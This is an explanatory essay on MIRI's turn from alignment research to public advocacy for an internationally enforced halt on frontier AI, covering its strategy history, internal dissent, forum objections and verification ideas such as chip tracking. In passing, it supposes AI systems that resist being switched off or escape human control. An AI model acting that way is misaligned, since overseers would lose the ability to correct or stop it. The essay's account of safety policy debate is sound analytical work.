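# MIRI's turn to public communication and how the AI safety community judges its earlier political restraint

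## Who in AI safety stayed out of politics before 2023, and why?

AI safety is the work of preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. For roughly the field's first two decades, people in it mostly wrote research papers, and few campaigned or lobbied. In January 2024 one of its oldest organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced that it would probably prioritise policy and communications over research from then on. Others in the field have since argued about whether the earlier restraint was a mistake. The answer depends on what these people chose not to do and on their reasons at the time.

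They worried most about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* gives the usual argument. A machine far more intelligent than people could use that intelligence to gain a decisive advantage over them. If its behaviour were then incompatible with human well-being, the result could be an existential catastrophe, even if the machine had no consciousness or ill will.

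Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. One of its problems is how to design a system that lets people switch it off and has no incentive to stop them. Governance research deals with laws, treaties and institutions. Its questions include who would decide when a smarter-than-human system was safe to deploy, and whether states need a treaty to prevent an arms race (Wiblin, 2017, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*). Advocacy is the attempt to change what the public or officials believe or do, for example by asking a senator to support a treaty rather than studying whether it could work.

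MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, and it turned to alignment around 2003, according to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), written by its new chief executive. Much of the field's money came from effective altruists, people who use evidence and argument to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. Their largest funder of AI safety was Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025), which drew on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, made AI risk a major priority in 2016. The governance researchers were a small circle, and many of them worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford group around the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

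### Four ways of holding back

"Restraint" can mean not addressing the general public, not lobbying, using milder language than one's beliefs call for, or funding research but not advocacy. A person can do any one of these without the others, and only some of this restraint was deliberate.

MIRI deliberately cut back its public outreach. Its main channel had been the Singularity Summit, an annual conference. In April 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put much less effort into outreach. It thought that more outreach might not achieve much, and that FHI and a new centre at Cambridge were taking up the job with a university prestige that MIRI could not match. A year later, in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI cut outreach further and named others who would carry it on, including the Future of Life Institute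 (FLI), a nonprofit with ties to MIT, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading AI textbook. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) lists 14 technical papers and reports for that year. Under outreach, it lists some talks and media stories, a short book, and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which MIRI had found surprisingly effective. MIRI thought others would do outreach better, and none of this shows that it opposed telling the public about the danger.

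Lobbying is a harder case, because MIRI's plans of 2013 and 2014 do not mention it, even as an option to reject. MIRI gave its view of regulation in 2016, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for advice on AI. MIRI warned that developers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety, and it suggested incentives for them to cooperate across companies and countries. But it recommended "against broad regulatory interventions in this space", citing experts' uncertainty and the good that AI might do in the near future, and asked for technical research instead. Bostrom, replying for FHI, likewise proposed four research topics.

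The government's report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans at all strategically important tasks, "should have little impact on current policy". In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), MIRI nonetheless called the result very promising because the report acknowledged the debate and recommended investment in research. Another reply that MIRI reprinted shows how easily people who saw no danger at all could use such moderation to support their case. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, dismissed "doomsday scenarios" and argued for leaving the technology alone, quoting FLI's statement that the best way to win the race between the power of technology and human wisdom was "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter".

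So MIRI had an opening to ask for controls and advised against them. The reason it did no sustained lobbying, though, seems to be that it had much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement. Its chief executive wrote in the 2024 update that MIRI held this view until recently, and that the difficulties of an agreement looked obvious. The governance researchers, by contrast, had a stated position on acting early. Flynn (2017), in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, reported "a wide consensus in the community" that, apart from a few robust recommendations, nobody should act or propose concrete policy prematurely. Carrick Flynn was then project manager of FHI's AI strategy programme, but he wrote in a personal capacity.

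MIRI's reply to the White House is also an early example of mild wording. MIRI did not use the word "extinction", distanced the concern from Hollywood films, and compared it to the difficulty of designing a tax code without bad side effects. Its co-founder Yudkowsky (2008) had been much blunter in a chapter for an Oxford University Press volume, arguing that an AI with advanced nanotechnology would be fatal to humanity unless its goals took people into account, since it could find other uses for the atoms in their bodies. MIRI gave no reason for the gentler language of 2016, which may have been a tactic or just the usual way to write to a government office.

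Open Philanthropy worded its writing about AI risk carefully on principle. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky hoped to raise interest in the risks "without causing people to view AI as more threatening than positive". He preferred the term "transformative AI", which he defined in a companion post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition leaves open whether the change is for the better. But it is not obvious that his wording understated what he believed, because he expected the consequences of AI to be positive on balance, and his rough impression was that a catastrophic accident did not have a high overall likelihood.

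The same post made the preference for research over advocacy explicit. Karnofsky planned to fund existing organisations, technical work, independent policy analysis, and fellowships to train more specialists, and he did not list campaigns. He worried that people Open Philanthropy paid to talk about misuse of AI would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible, which might lead to bad regulation. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that Open Philanthropy had given around $7.5 million to work on AI risk by then. The largest grant, $5.5 million, went to launch Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

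Some of this pattern had little to do with fear of advocacy. Karnofsky thought philanthropy worked best when it supported the slow growth of a field, and he saw few projects of any kind that were ready for funding. According to Dewey in *Potential risks from advanced AI*, effective altruists had also historically put less emphasis on risks from the policies of powerful actors.

Some of the community did speak publicly before 2023. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument well beyond specialists, and FLI published open letters. One of them, on autonomous weapons, had more than 20,000 signatories by 2016, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an article reposted by Lifeboat Foundation. In 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, opened at Georgetown University in Washington.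 Carrick Flynn became a research fellow there, according to Brookings' *Carrick Flynn*.

### The reasons people gave at the time

The simplest reason was that it seemed too early to regulate AI. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, but thought it might well be over a century away. In his view, the systems of 2016 posed few risks and did significant good, and rules made then would slow the good work or push research underground or abroad. He was willing to consider funding credible analysis of whether and when governments should step in, even if the analysts concluded that governments should stay out for the foreseeable future.

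Flynn also thought it was too early, but because nobody knew what to ask for. He saw no clear answer on whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, have national AI laboratories, or hold developers strictly liable for accidents. He had even heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that antitrust law might do harm in this field and that invasive surveillance might do good. Only three recommendations to governments seemed robust to him: fund safety research, commit to the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, joint research between governments.

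Karnofsky's objection holds only until AI systems become dangerous enough to justify the burden of rules, while Flynn's holds until research has settled what good policy would be, which has no set date.

Both men also feared mistakes that would be hard to undo. Flynn pointed out that a movement that has just lobbied for a law and won is unlikely to be able to get the opposite law passed. Karnofsky worried about reputations. He believed efforts to raise the profile of AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate media coverage, and that more of it could turn AI researchers who opposed regulation against the whole subject.

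He had some grounds for this. In the replies to the White House that MIRI collected, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for the field, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It warned against curtailing research because of "false perceptions of threat". But Karnofsky's own team met fewer strong sceptics than it had expected when it talked to researchers. The team had asked for 35 conversations, deliberately sought out critics, and held 25 by the time he wrote. A few prominent people whom the team suspected of being highly sceptical had declined to talk, so the sample probably understates researchers' scepticism.

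There is less evidence of a fear that AI might become a partisan issue. The governance researcher Miles Brundage warned, in a comment printed in Flynn's endnotes, that large new government projects might "politicize the issue more than might be optimal". This is a weaker claim than predicting that AI would divide the political parties, which neither Flynn nor Karnofsky did in these posts.

The worry that publicity might speed up a race is also easier to infer than to find stated directly. Flynn thought it much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He had heard arguments that drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad, but he called them tentative and weak and attributed them to nobody as a firm position. Dewey defined "strategic risks" as those that could arise from influential actors' reactions to the prospect of advanced AI. That suggests a reason for discretion,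 since a government that learns how AI might overpower its makers also learns how AI might overpower the government's rivals.

Another reason was who was available to do the work. MIRI claimed a comparative advantage in the mathematics of alignment, to which it thought Yudkowsky had contributed more than anyone. Mathematics could also draw in outsiders, because a mathematician could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing any of MIRI's beliefs about the future. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on one of MIRI's draft results within hours of its being posted. In AI governance, Flynn thought that very few people could turn vague, entangled questions about strategy into ones that others could research, and that until they did, lobbyists and lawyers would have nothing definite to push for.

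Yudkowsky (2008) had already made a broader argument. He sorted strategies by whether they need the cooperation of everyone, a majority, or one determined group. A political movement, he argued, needs a majority and takes decades and great luck, and history books focus on the few that succeeded. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier than bringing about global political change. Even a majority would not be enough if a single defector could build an AI powerful enough to be fatal, and stopping a technology completely tended to require unanimity, which he called impossible. He therefore worked in the hope that whoever built the first such AI would build it safely. MIRI now demands an enforced international halt, the kind of strategy he then thought unachievable.

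Waiting had critics at the time. A forum user called klevanoff replied to Flynn's post that delay could do as much harm as a poor recommendation. klevanoff argued that while careful people held back, others with less concern for rigour or human welfare would get their own policies adopted, and that people who gain standing with policymakers early tend to have more influence later. China had just published a national AI strategy, and Washington think tanks were hiring.

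Flynn did, however, urge readers to seek positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, so that they could mobilise quickly once research had shown which direction to take. His post is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

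## Why did MIRI move from alignment research to politics?

MIRI had changed its strategy several times before it turned to politics. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, described the changes in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. In 2000 the founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then looked into how to make such a machine friendly and concluded that this assumption was completely wrong, so MIRI turned to alignment in about 2003. Between roughly 2006 and 2012, MIRI mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about existential risk and about reasoning well.

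In 2013, the year it cut back its outreach, MIRI turned to what it calls agent foundations. This is mathematical research on how an idealised reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, for example when it is itself part of the world it is reasoning about. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI from 2015 to 2023, explained the approach in 2015 with a question: what would researchers still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler? (The quotation comes from *What just happened?*, a retrospective on the alignment field.)

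People still disagree about who would have used the results of MIRI's research. In the comments under *What just happened?*, Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of MIRI's strategy, wrote that MIRI had spent years planning to build a self-improving "Friendly AI" with a small team. The post's author asked for evidence that MIRI still planned this in 2016. Wei Dai answered that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013 and had not clearly retracted it until much later, but that by 2016 it was moving towards a more limited AI that would carry out a "pivotal act", an action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous AI. Under either plan, a technical team would deal with careless developers, and no treaty was necessary. If that team had no real chance of succeeding, somebody else would have to stop those developers, and governments were the obvious candidates.

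### The research push of 2017

In 2017 MIRI added a research programme that involved much more engineering. Modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a training program repeatedly makes small adjustments to a huge set of numbers so that the system makes fewer errors. The result may work very well even though nobody designed its inner workings or understands them in detail. MIRI hoped to find different foundations for building an AI, so that its reasoning would be transparent to people from the start. MIRI was also moving away from the public in these years. In 2018 it adopted a policy of not disclosing much of its research by default, to prevent misuse, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

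In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the subject was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was flawed. He was more confident that it had gone too slowly. Alignment researchers have to finish before somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and he argued that a project too slow to meet that deadline is better abandoned. At least one MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* in a personal capacity, has defended a research push of 2020 and 2021, presumably the last phase of the same programme, as "absolutely the right bet", although it led to essentially nothing.

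In December 2020, MIRI still seemed to be planning for research rather than a political campaign, so failed research may not explain its later move into politics. It named three things it might do next, all of them research: house a more varied set of projects, commit to an entirely new approach to alignment, or carry its old ideas over into new plans. MIRI was not short of money. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and decided not to hold a formal winter fundraiser. It was also thinking of leaving Berkeley, because many of its researchers had worked better in the quieter places where they had spent the pandemic.

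### Two years of pessimism

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, supporting its older research on a smaller scale, and writing down its background views, which were bleak. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fools' joke and MIRI had not adopted the strategy, but Yudkowsky was serious about the pessimism. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarised the post as making three claims: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work; people should therefore try to maximise the log odds of survival; and the way to do this is to adopt the mindset of "dying with dignity".

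The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. On this scale, every tenfold improvement in the odds counts the same. Going from 1:10,000 to 1:1,000 counts as much as going from 1:10 to 1:1, although the first step adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival and the second adds about 41 points. A higher probability always means higher log odds, so the scale does not change which of two plans is better if their chances are known. It does make small gains feel worthwhile to someone who expects to lose. Ladish accepted the first two claims for the sake of argument but objected to the third, because he found the mindset depressing and doubted that it would help him improve the odds.

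Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" two months later. He argued that nobody was on course to solve the listed difficulties in time, and that researchers would have to get the answer right on the "first critical try". Engineers can learn from a bridge that falls down, but a failure with an AI capable of killing everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. In the version on its website, MIRI noted that Yudkowsky did not claim any of the difficulties would be impossible for human scientists to overcome if they had 100 years and unlimited retries.

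Pessimism explains why MIRI lost interest in its old plans, but not why it changed course when it did. A commenter under *What just happened?* cited an interview in which Yudkowsky said he did his "crying in 2015". If he lost hope then, it was some eight years before MIRI changed course.

### What happened in 2023

Some of the news made MIRI even more pessimistic. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 (which powered the first version of ChatGPT) and GPT-4 impressed some MIRI staff more than they had expected. They now found it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. That autumn, MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years away AGI was. The median answer was 9 and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier of 52.

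The public's reaction was encouraging. In February Yudkowsky argued in an interview on the podcast *Bankless* that AI was almost certain to end humanity. In March he called in a *TIME* article for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs (the computations that produce a new AI model), enforced by an international agreement. Harlan Stewart, who later took over MIRI's newsletter, wrote that the article was the most viewed page on the *TIME* website for a week and led to some concerned questions at a White House press briefing. In the article Yudkowsky mentioned how reasonable many non-specialists had been when they first heard about the risk.

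In *TIME*, Yudkowsky also wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant this as a way to enforce an agreement, but the sentence was easy to quote against him. A member of MIRI's communications staff, who had helped edit the draft before joining MIRI, later said they had not anticipated how people would receive the wording and were comfortable calling it a mistake.

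Then others began to say similar things. Bourgon thought the public statements of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, were pivotal. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of scientists and public figures. MIRI concluded that the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being dismissed as extreme, had moved.

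In December Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators invited Bourgon and fifteen others to a forum on "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Schumer opened the forum by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability of a catastrophe from AI. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of the year.

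The Senate forum can hardly have caused the turn, since Bourgon had become chief executive by October and, according to Stewart, his appointment coincided with the change of strategy. At most it confirmed a decision MIRI had already made. The traffic figures for the *TIME* article measure how many people read it, which doesn't show that they agreed with it. Someone from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies how to communicate the danger, commented under the update that it had measured the article's effectiveness and that the numbers were "actually pretty good", which is somewhat better evidence. Asking about p(doom) does not commit a senator to stopping anything, however. Bourgon seems to have recognized this, because he wrote that public opinion would have to shift further before the world took sufficient action.

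### The argument of the January 2024 update

Bourgon believed that people might soon build AI smarter than themselves and that, as things stood, this would very likely kill everyone. He thought researchers were very unlikely to solve alignment first. Governments could prevent the disaster, in his view, by agreeing to halt progress towards such systems, and this looked less far-fetched after 2023 than before. He still thought policy efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but he put them first because every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

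MIRI's communications serve this policy goal, and it published a strategy for them in May 2024. Research would continue, but Bourgon doubted that technical work would produce results in time unless policy gave it more time. Yudkowsky and Soares went further than the institute as a whole. They thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human minds, for example by copying them into computers. In their view, MIRI would not return directly to alignment research even if AI development were halted.

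The argument holds even for someone pessimistic about politics, as long as they now rank it above alignment research. The numbers used here to illustrate this are invented, and nobody at MIRI has given them. Suppose someone at MIRI sees two ways to avoid catastrophe and, for simplicity, treats them as mutually exclusive, so that their probabilities can be added.

| Date (all probabilities invented) | Technical solution in time | Enforced halt | Total |
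|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| End of 2022 | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| End of 2023 | 2% | 4% | 6% |

In the table, a halt still has only a 4 per cent chance of success at the end of 2023, and the overall outlook is much worse than in 2016, but politics has become the better bet. This would also have happened if the chance of a halt had stayed at 1 per cent while the chance of a technical solution fell to 0.5 per cent. Bourgon reported that MIRI had become both more hopeful about governments and less hopeful about a technical solution. He also wrote that the situation looked "a little less bleak" than a year earlier, which is why the total in the table rises slightly in 2023.

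The table leaves out how much difference a particular organisation's own work would make. Suppose a year of MIRI's research would raise the chance of a technical solution from 2 to 2.2 per cent, while a year of its political work would raise the chance of a halt only from 4 to 4.1 per cent. MIRI should then stay in research, even though a halt is more likely than a technical solution. Bourgon did not make this comparison explicitly. He came closest when he cited the "moderate success" of MIRI's own communications, which is at least some evidence that MIRI itself could reach people.

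The ranking also depends on how hard alignment is. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, Herd wrote that if alignment is very hard, people must shut AI development down or will probably die, and if it is less difficult, they should mainly work hard on alignment. Someone replied that this does not quite follow, because a person could think doom likely and still believe that government involvement would make it more likely. The table leaves out this possibility because it rests on the assumption that a failed attempt at a halt does no harm. Bourgon's update does not address it either, though he argued that an attempt that failed at first could still help by setting precedents for governments to build on after a serious accident.

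MIRI's pessimism about alignment is partly about how people approach the problem. Soares has complained that people wrongly think he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. He has compared it to other scientific fields that humanity has mastered, and said he lost hope because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a post by an outside observer who agrees with MIRI on this point, traces much of MIRI's position to a low opinion of how competently people and societies act under competition. On that view, humanity could fail even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy, so the case for a halt depends less on any one technical claim. But relying on governments also seems stranger, since they consist of the same people, and MIRI can only answer that the alternatives look worse.

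### Objections from inside and outside MIRI

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed with the overall choice, and Bourgon included her dissent in a footnote to the update. She accepted that MIRI could contribute to a push for regulation in the short term, but thought its comparative advantage over the medium to long term lay more in research. She thought MIRI should keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people for experimental work. She wanted that research to support regulation, for instance by working out how safety standards could make scientifically sound use of measurements.

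Thiergart also disagreed with Bourgon about the audience. Bourgon wanted to reach policymakers and the people who might influence them, including the general public. Thiergart thought there was a greater shortage of technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government science advisers, regulators and decision makers at the AI companies. She expected more from persuading the companies and building consensus among researchers than from regulation in the next one to three years.

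Bourgon printed no reply to her, but within months MIRI was setting up a team to research the technical side of regulation, which was close to the research she had asked for. The team was at first just Thiergart and her colleague Peter Barnett, and MIRI hoped to expand it to between five and eight people by the end of the year. Stewart said it would look for weaknesses in the companies' safety policies, study alternative safety standards and advise policymakers. Her main disagreement with MIRI remained, because its top priority was still public communication and policy change.

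The other objections come from readers on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. A user called aysja thought that technical alignment might be solved within ten years, perhaps much sooner. By aysja's estimate, only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that nobody could succeed. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they believed carried light, until Einstein solved the puzzle by dropping an assumption the others shared. Nobody can see this kind of progress coming. aysja therefore wanted more support for people with unusual approaches, and worried that the push towards policy would draw people away from such work.

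MIRI had already conceded part of this when Bourgon wrote in the update that any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction. The disagreement is about whether to count on one in time, and aysja's example also supports MIRI's side. Physicists could spend decades on a mistaken idea because nothing terrible would happen if they were late, whereas half of MIRI's researchers who answered the poll expected AGI within about nine years. Still, aysja's argument is a reason for the whole field not to follow MIRI into politics, because a surprise is less likely if few people are looking for one.

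Another commenter complained that MIRI had demoralised young researchers by "giving up" on the technical problem. Someone who had also found the decision demoralising replied that people should do what they think will work rather than keep up a hopeless effort to keep others trying. That is a fair defence of MIRI's honesty, though it does not show that the effort was hopeless.

Wei Dai raised a more awkward problem with staking MIRI's public case on the difficulty of alignment. Yudkowsky had written on Twitter that civilisation in its present state would not solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions could not tell real progress from bogus progress. Wei Dai replied that, in that case, policymakers could not tell that Yudkowsky was right either. If the next few years brought real or apparent progress on alignment, MIRI and the people close to it might lose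 so much credibility that nobody would listen to their other reasons for slowing down. Others who called for a pause could suffer by association. Wei Dai himself put the chance of doom from a failure of alignment at about one half, and the chance of doom even if alignment succeeded at about one half as well, which he thought more than enough to justify a pause.

A user called orthonormal answered that MIRI was right to say what it believed, and that if it turned out to be wrong about alignment, people should trust it less on other subjects too. A MIRI employee agreed, saying that the belief that nobody would solve alignment in time was central to MIRI's case, and that without it they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". The employee thought it would be misleading to campaign on reasons that mattered less to MIRI just because they were safer, but added that MIRI's case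 did not depend entirely on its most pessimistic claim. In the employee's view, policymakers can find out fairly easily that alignment is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it, but it is much harder for them to judge whether a solution is generations away.

This reply works well if the progress is real, since MIRI ought then to lose the argument, but less well if the progress is illusory. The employee said that MIRI would argue against illusory progress directly, but by Yudkowsky's own account the institutions MIRI has to convince cannot tell it from real progress.

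## What does MIRI ask governments to do, and how does it try to persuade them?

MIRI wants the major powers to stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, worldwide. Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, stated this goal in MIRI's May 2024 communications strategy. She added in a footnote that it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human systems. MIRI wants people to build them, but only once they know how to do so safely. The proposed halt therefore has no fixed end date, and MIRI asks on its website for a delay "for as long as necessary".

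A halt of this kind would still allow much of today's AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. Soares made a similar distinction in an October 2026 interview, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems and researchers to turn to specialised ones, such as systems for cancer research or safer self-driving cars.

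MIRI does not expect governments to agree to this soon, so it also asks governments and AI companies to install an off-switch, which Duleba called "a less dramatic request". By this she meant that they should plan ahead, set up international controls on computing power strong enough to halt any dangerous AI development, and have quick procedures for using them. Governments could then stop AI development if they later decided to.

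People who think extinction is unlikely can still want an off-switch as a precaution. The AI company Anthropic came close to this position in June 2026, when it wrote that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced systems. MIRI's *Announcing*, a newsletter that also introduced a news channel, quoted the statement but went much further, urging readers to ask their political representatives to support a halt.

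An off-switch only helps if somebody decides to use it in time. In the same strategy, Duleba wrote that the capabilities that most concern MIRI cannot really be demonstrated, and that by the time they can, it will be too late. If she is right, governments that wait for clear proof of danger will wait too long, however good their off-switch is. So on MIRI's own view, building an off-switch is a way to prepare for the halt and cannot replace it.

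*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, treats the two as one scenario, "Off Switch and Halt", and compares it with three others. In one, "Light-Touch", governments carry on much as they do today. In another, "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow AI development through sabotage and deterrence. The team judged that every scenario except "Off Switch and Halt" carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and it called on the US national security community to build the ability to halt dangerous AI activities. This judgment depends heavily on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control, and the team started from MIRI's view on that.

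### Enforcing a halt

The Technical Governance Team, which began in 2024 with two people, works out how governments could enforce a halt. It first studied broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for frontier AI. In 2025 it worked with Soares, Yudkowsky and others on a draft treaty, which they published on their book's website. The team then developed the draft into the agreement by Scher and colleagues.

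The show notes for an interview with Bourgon on the podcast Clearer Thinking list chip tracking, training thresholds, inspections and an agreement between the United States and China as the main tools under discussion. The first three work through hardware. Anyone can copy a program or a published method, but training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which are hard to make and hide. *Do not accept*, a campaign website that MIRI launched in autumn 2026, cites an article on two companies that are chokepoints in the chip supply. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the chips.

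Chip tracking would tell governments who has the chips and where. A training threshold would cap the computation that anyone may use to train one model. That computation is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the number of seconds they run. As an invented example, suppose the cap is 10²⁴ operations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ per second. A company with 10,000 chips would reach the cap in about 28 hours, while someone with 10 hidden chips would need more than three years. Inspectors could therefore miss a few chips without much harm, but they would have to find every large collection and check what its owner uses it for.

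A cap also weakens over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. If a new method needed only a tenth as much, the person with 10 hidden chips could do in about four months what used to take three years. Governments would then have to lower the cap or restrict research into more efficient methods. A restriction on research is harder to verify than a cap, since some of this research needs little more than a few people and a modest number of chips.

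MIRI has said that it wrote its sample treaty to show that a global halt is possible. Even a draft whose rules fit together cannot show that inspectors would catch a government that cheats. In a late 2025 fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) wrote that the team was only beginning to work on specifics. It still wanted to find out what governments could do immediately to make tamper-proof checks on chip use possible, and which laws would require such checks. It hoped to turn the answers into "shovel-ready packages" for politicians. The team published a paper on ways to verify international AI agreements in March 2026, and six more papers that summer for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul.

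Even perfect inspections would be of little use if a country capable of building frontier AI refused to sign. MIRI's Joe Rogero therefore wrote a memo, "Promising Signals on AI Governance from China", that collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures. MIRI updated the memo on 13 October 2026 and says the statements show that China has been willing to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. The memo is a response to people who say that China would never even discuss the matter. But governments can discuss governance for years without intending to stop anything, so the statements are weak evidence that China would accept a halt.

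### The communications strategy of May 2024

Duleba based her plan on the claim that policymakers mostly deal in compromise. She feared that they would weaken any law meant to keep humanity alive so much that it no longer worked. She thought they would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone, including their children. She wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, not shift it.

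Policymakers and their staff were thus the main audience. Some of them cannot judge MIRI's argument, so MIRI also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with experience in national security. The general public was the third audience, because elected politicians want to please their voters. Duleba did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts and did not think MIRI needed to. Going without their support is risky, because an adviser who cannot judge the argument will probably ask what most experts think.

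MIRI also wanted to keep its technical readers. Duleba called them its biggest advocates and the people least likely to be swayed by a charismatic campaign for the other side. She thought only they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

Several people had told Duleba that MIRI should be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window and save its credibility. She declined for three reasons. First, many other organisations already took the pragmatic approach, and she wrote that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but watered down the message in public, so there was room for somebody candid. Second, she thought audiences know when someone is manipulating them and have grown numb to it. Third, and most importantly, she believed pragmatic language would never get governments to do something as drastic as MIRI was asking.

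These reasons do not depend on one another. One blunt organisation can be useful as part of a division of labour even if moderate groups are making good progress. But if Duleba was right that pragmatic language cannot get the job done, the moderate groups are wasting much of their effort, at least as far as a halt is concerned. She offered no data for either claim. She accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term, but expected its reputation for straight talk to survive.

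MIRI distinguished "rock" content, which should stay useful for years, from "wave" content, which responds to the news. Someone might first hear about the danger on a talk show (wave), then look up MIRI's website or read a book (rock), and then subscribe to a newsletter that keeps reminding them (wave). Duleba wanted to begin with the rock content: a new website for newcomers, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for points the book would have to leave out.

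She also said her team would not invest in protests or other grassroots work, which did not suit MIRI's strengths and which others were already doing, although some of MIRI's staff joined protests as individuals. The team would not build demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities, although it supported people who did. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because MIRI was already short of his time and energy and wanted to find another spokesperson.

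### What MIRI has done with its staff and money

At the start of 2024 the communications team was just Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of the work alone since 2014. According to Mitchell Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the team hired three people, including Howe, by the end of April. Towards the end of the year Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien took over some of her duties. By late 2025 the team had about seven full-time staff, including Soares and Yudkowsky.

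Howe is fairly candid about how little the team published in 2024. The new website missed its planned launch dates and didn't appear until early 2025. Trouble with web developers caused some of the delay, but the text was the hardest part, because MIRI was used to readers who knew much more about the subject. Its staff agreed about the danger and the need for a halt, but Howe was surprised at how much they disagreed about how to reach audiences. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people misread MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group doubted that the other's approach would work. By spring, Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything.

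The team tried to settle some of these questions by experiment. Rogero tried services for testing messages quickly, and Duleba held long interviews with people who had varying knowledge of AI risk. These efforts produced new hypotheses that still needed testing. Media interest had fallen somewhat since 2023, when journalists wanted more interviews than MIRI could give. Howe wrote that some colleagues were disappointed with how little they had published, and that in 2025 the team would publish sooner, even if it was not fully satisfied with the wording.

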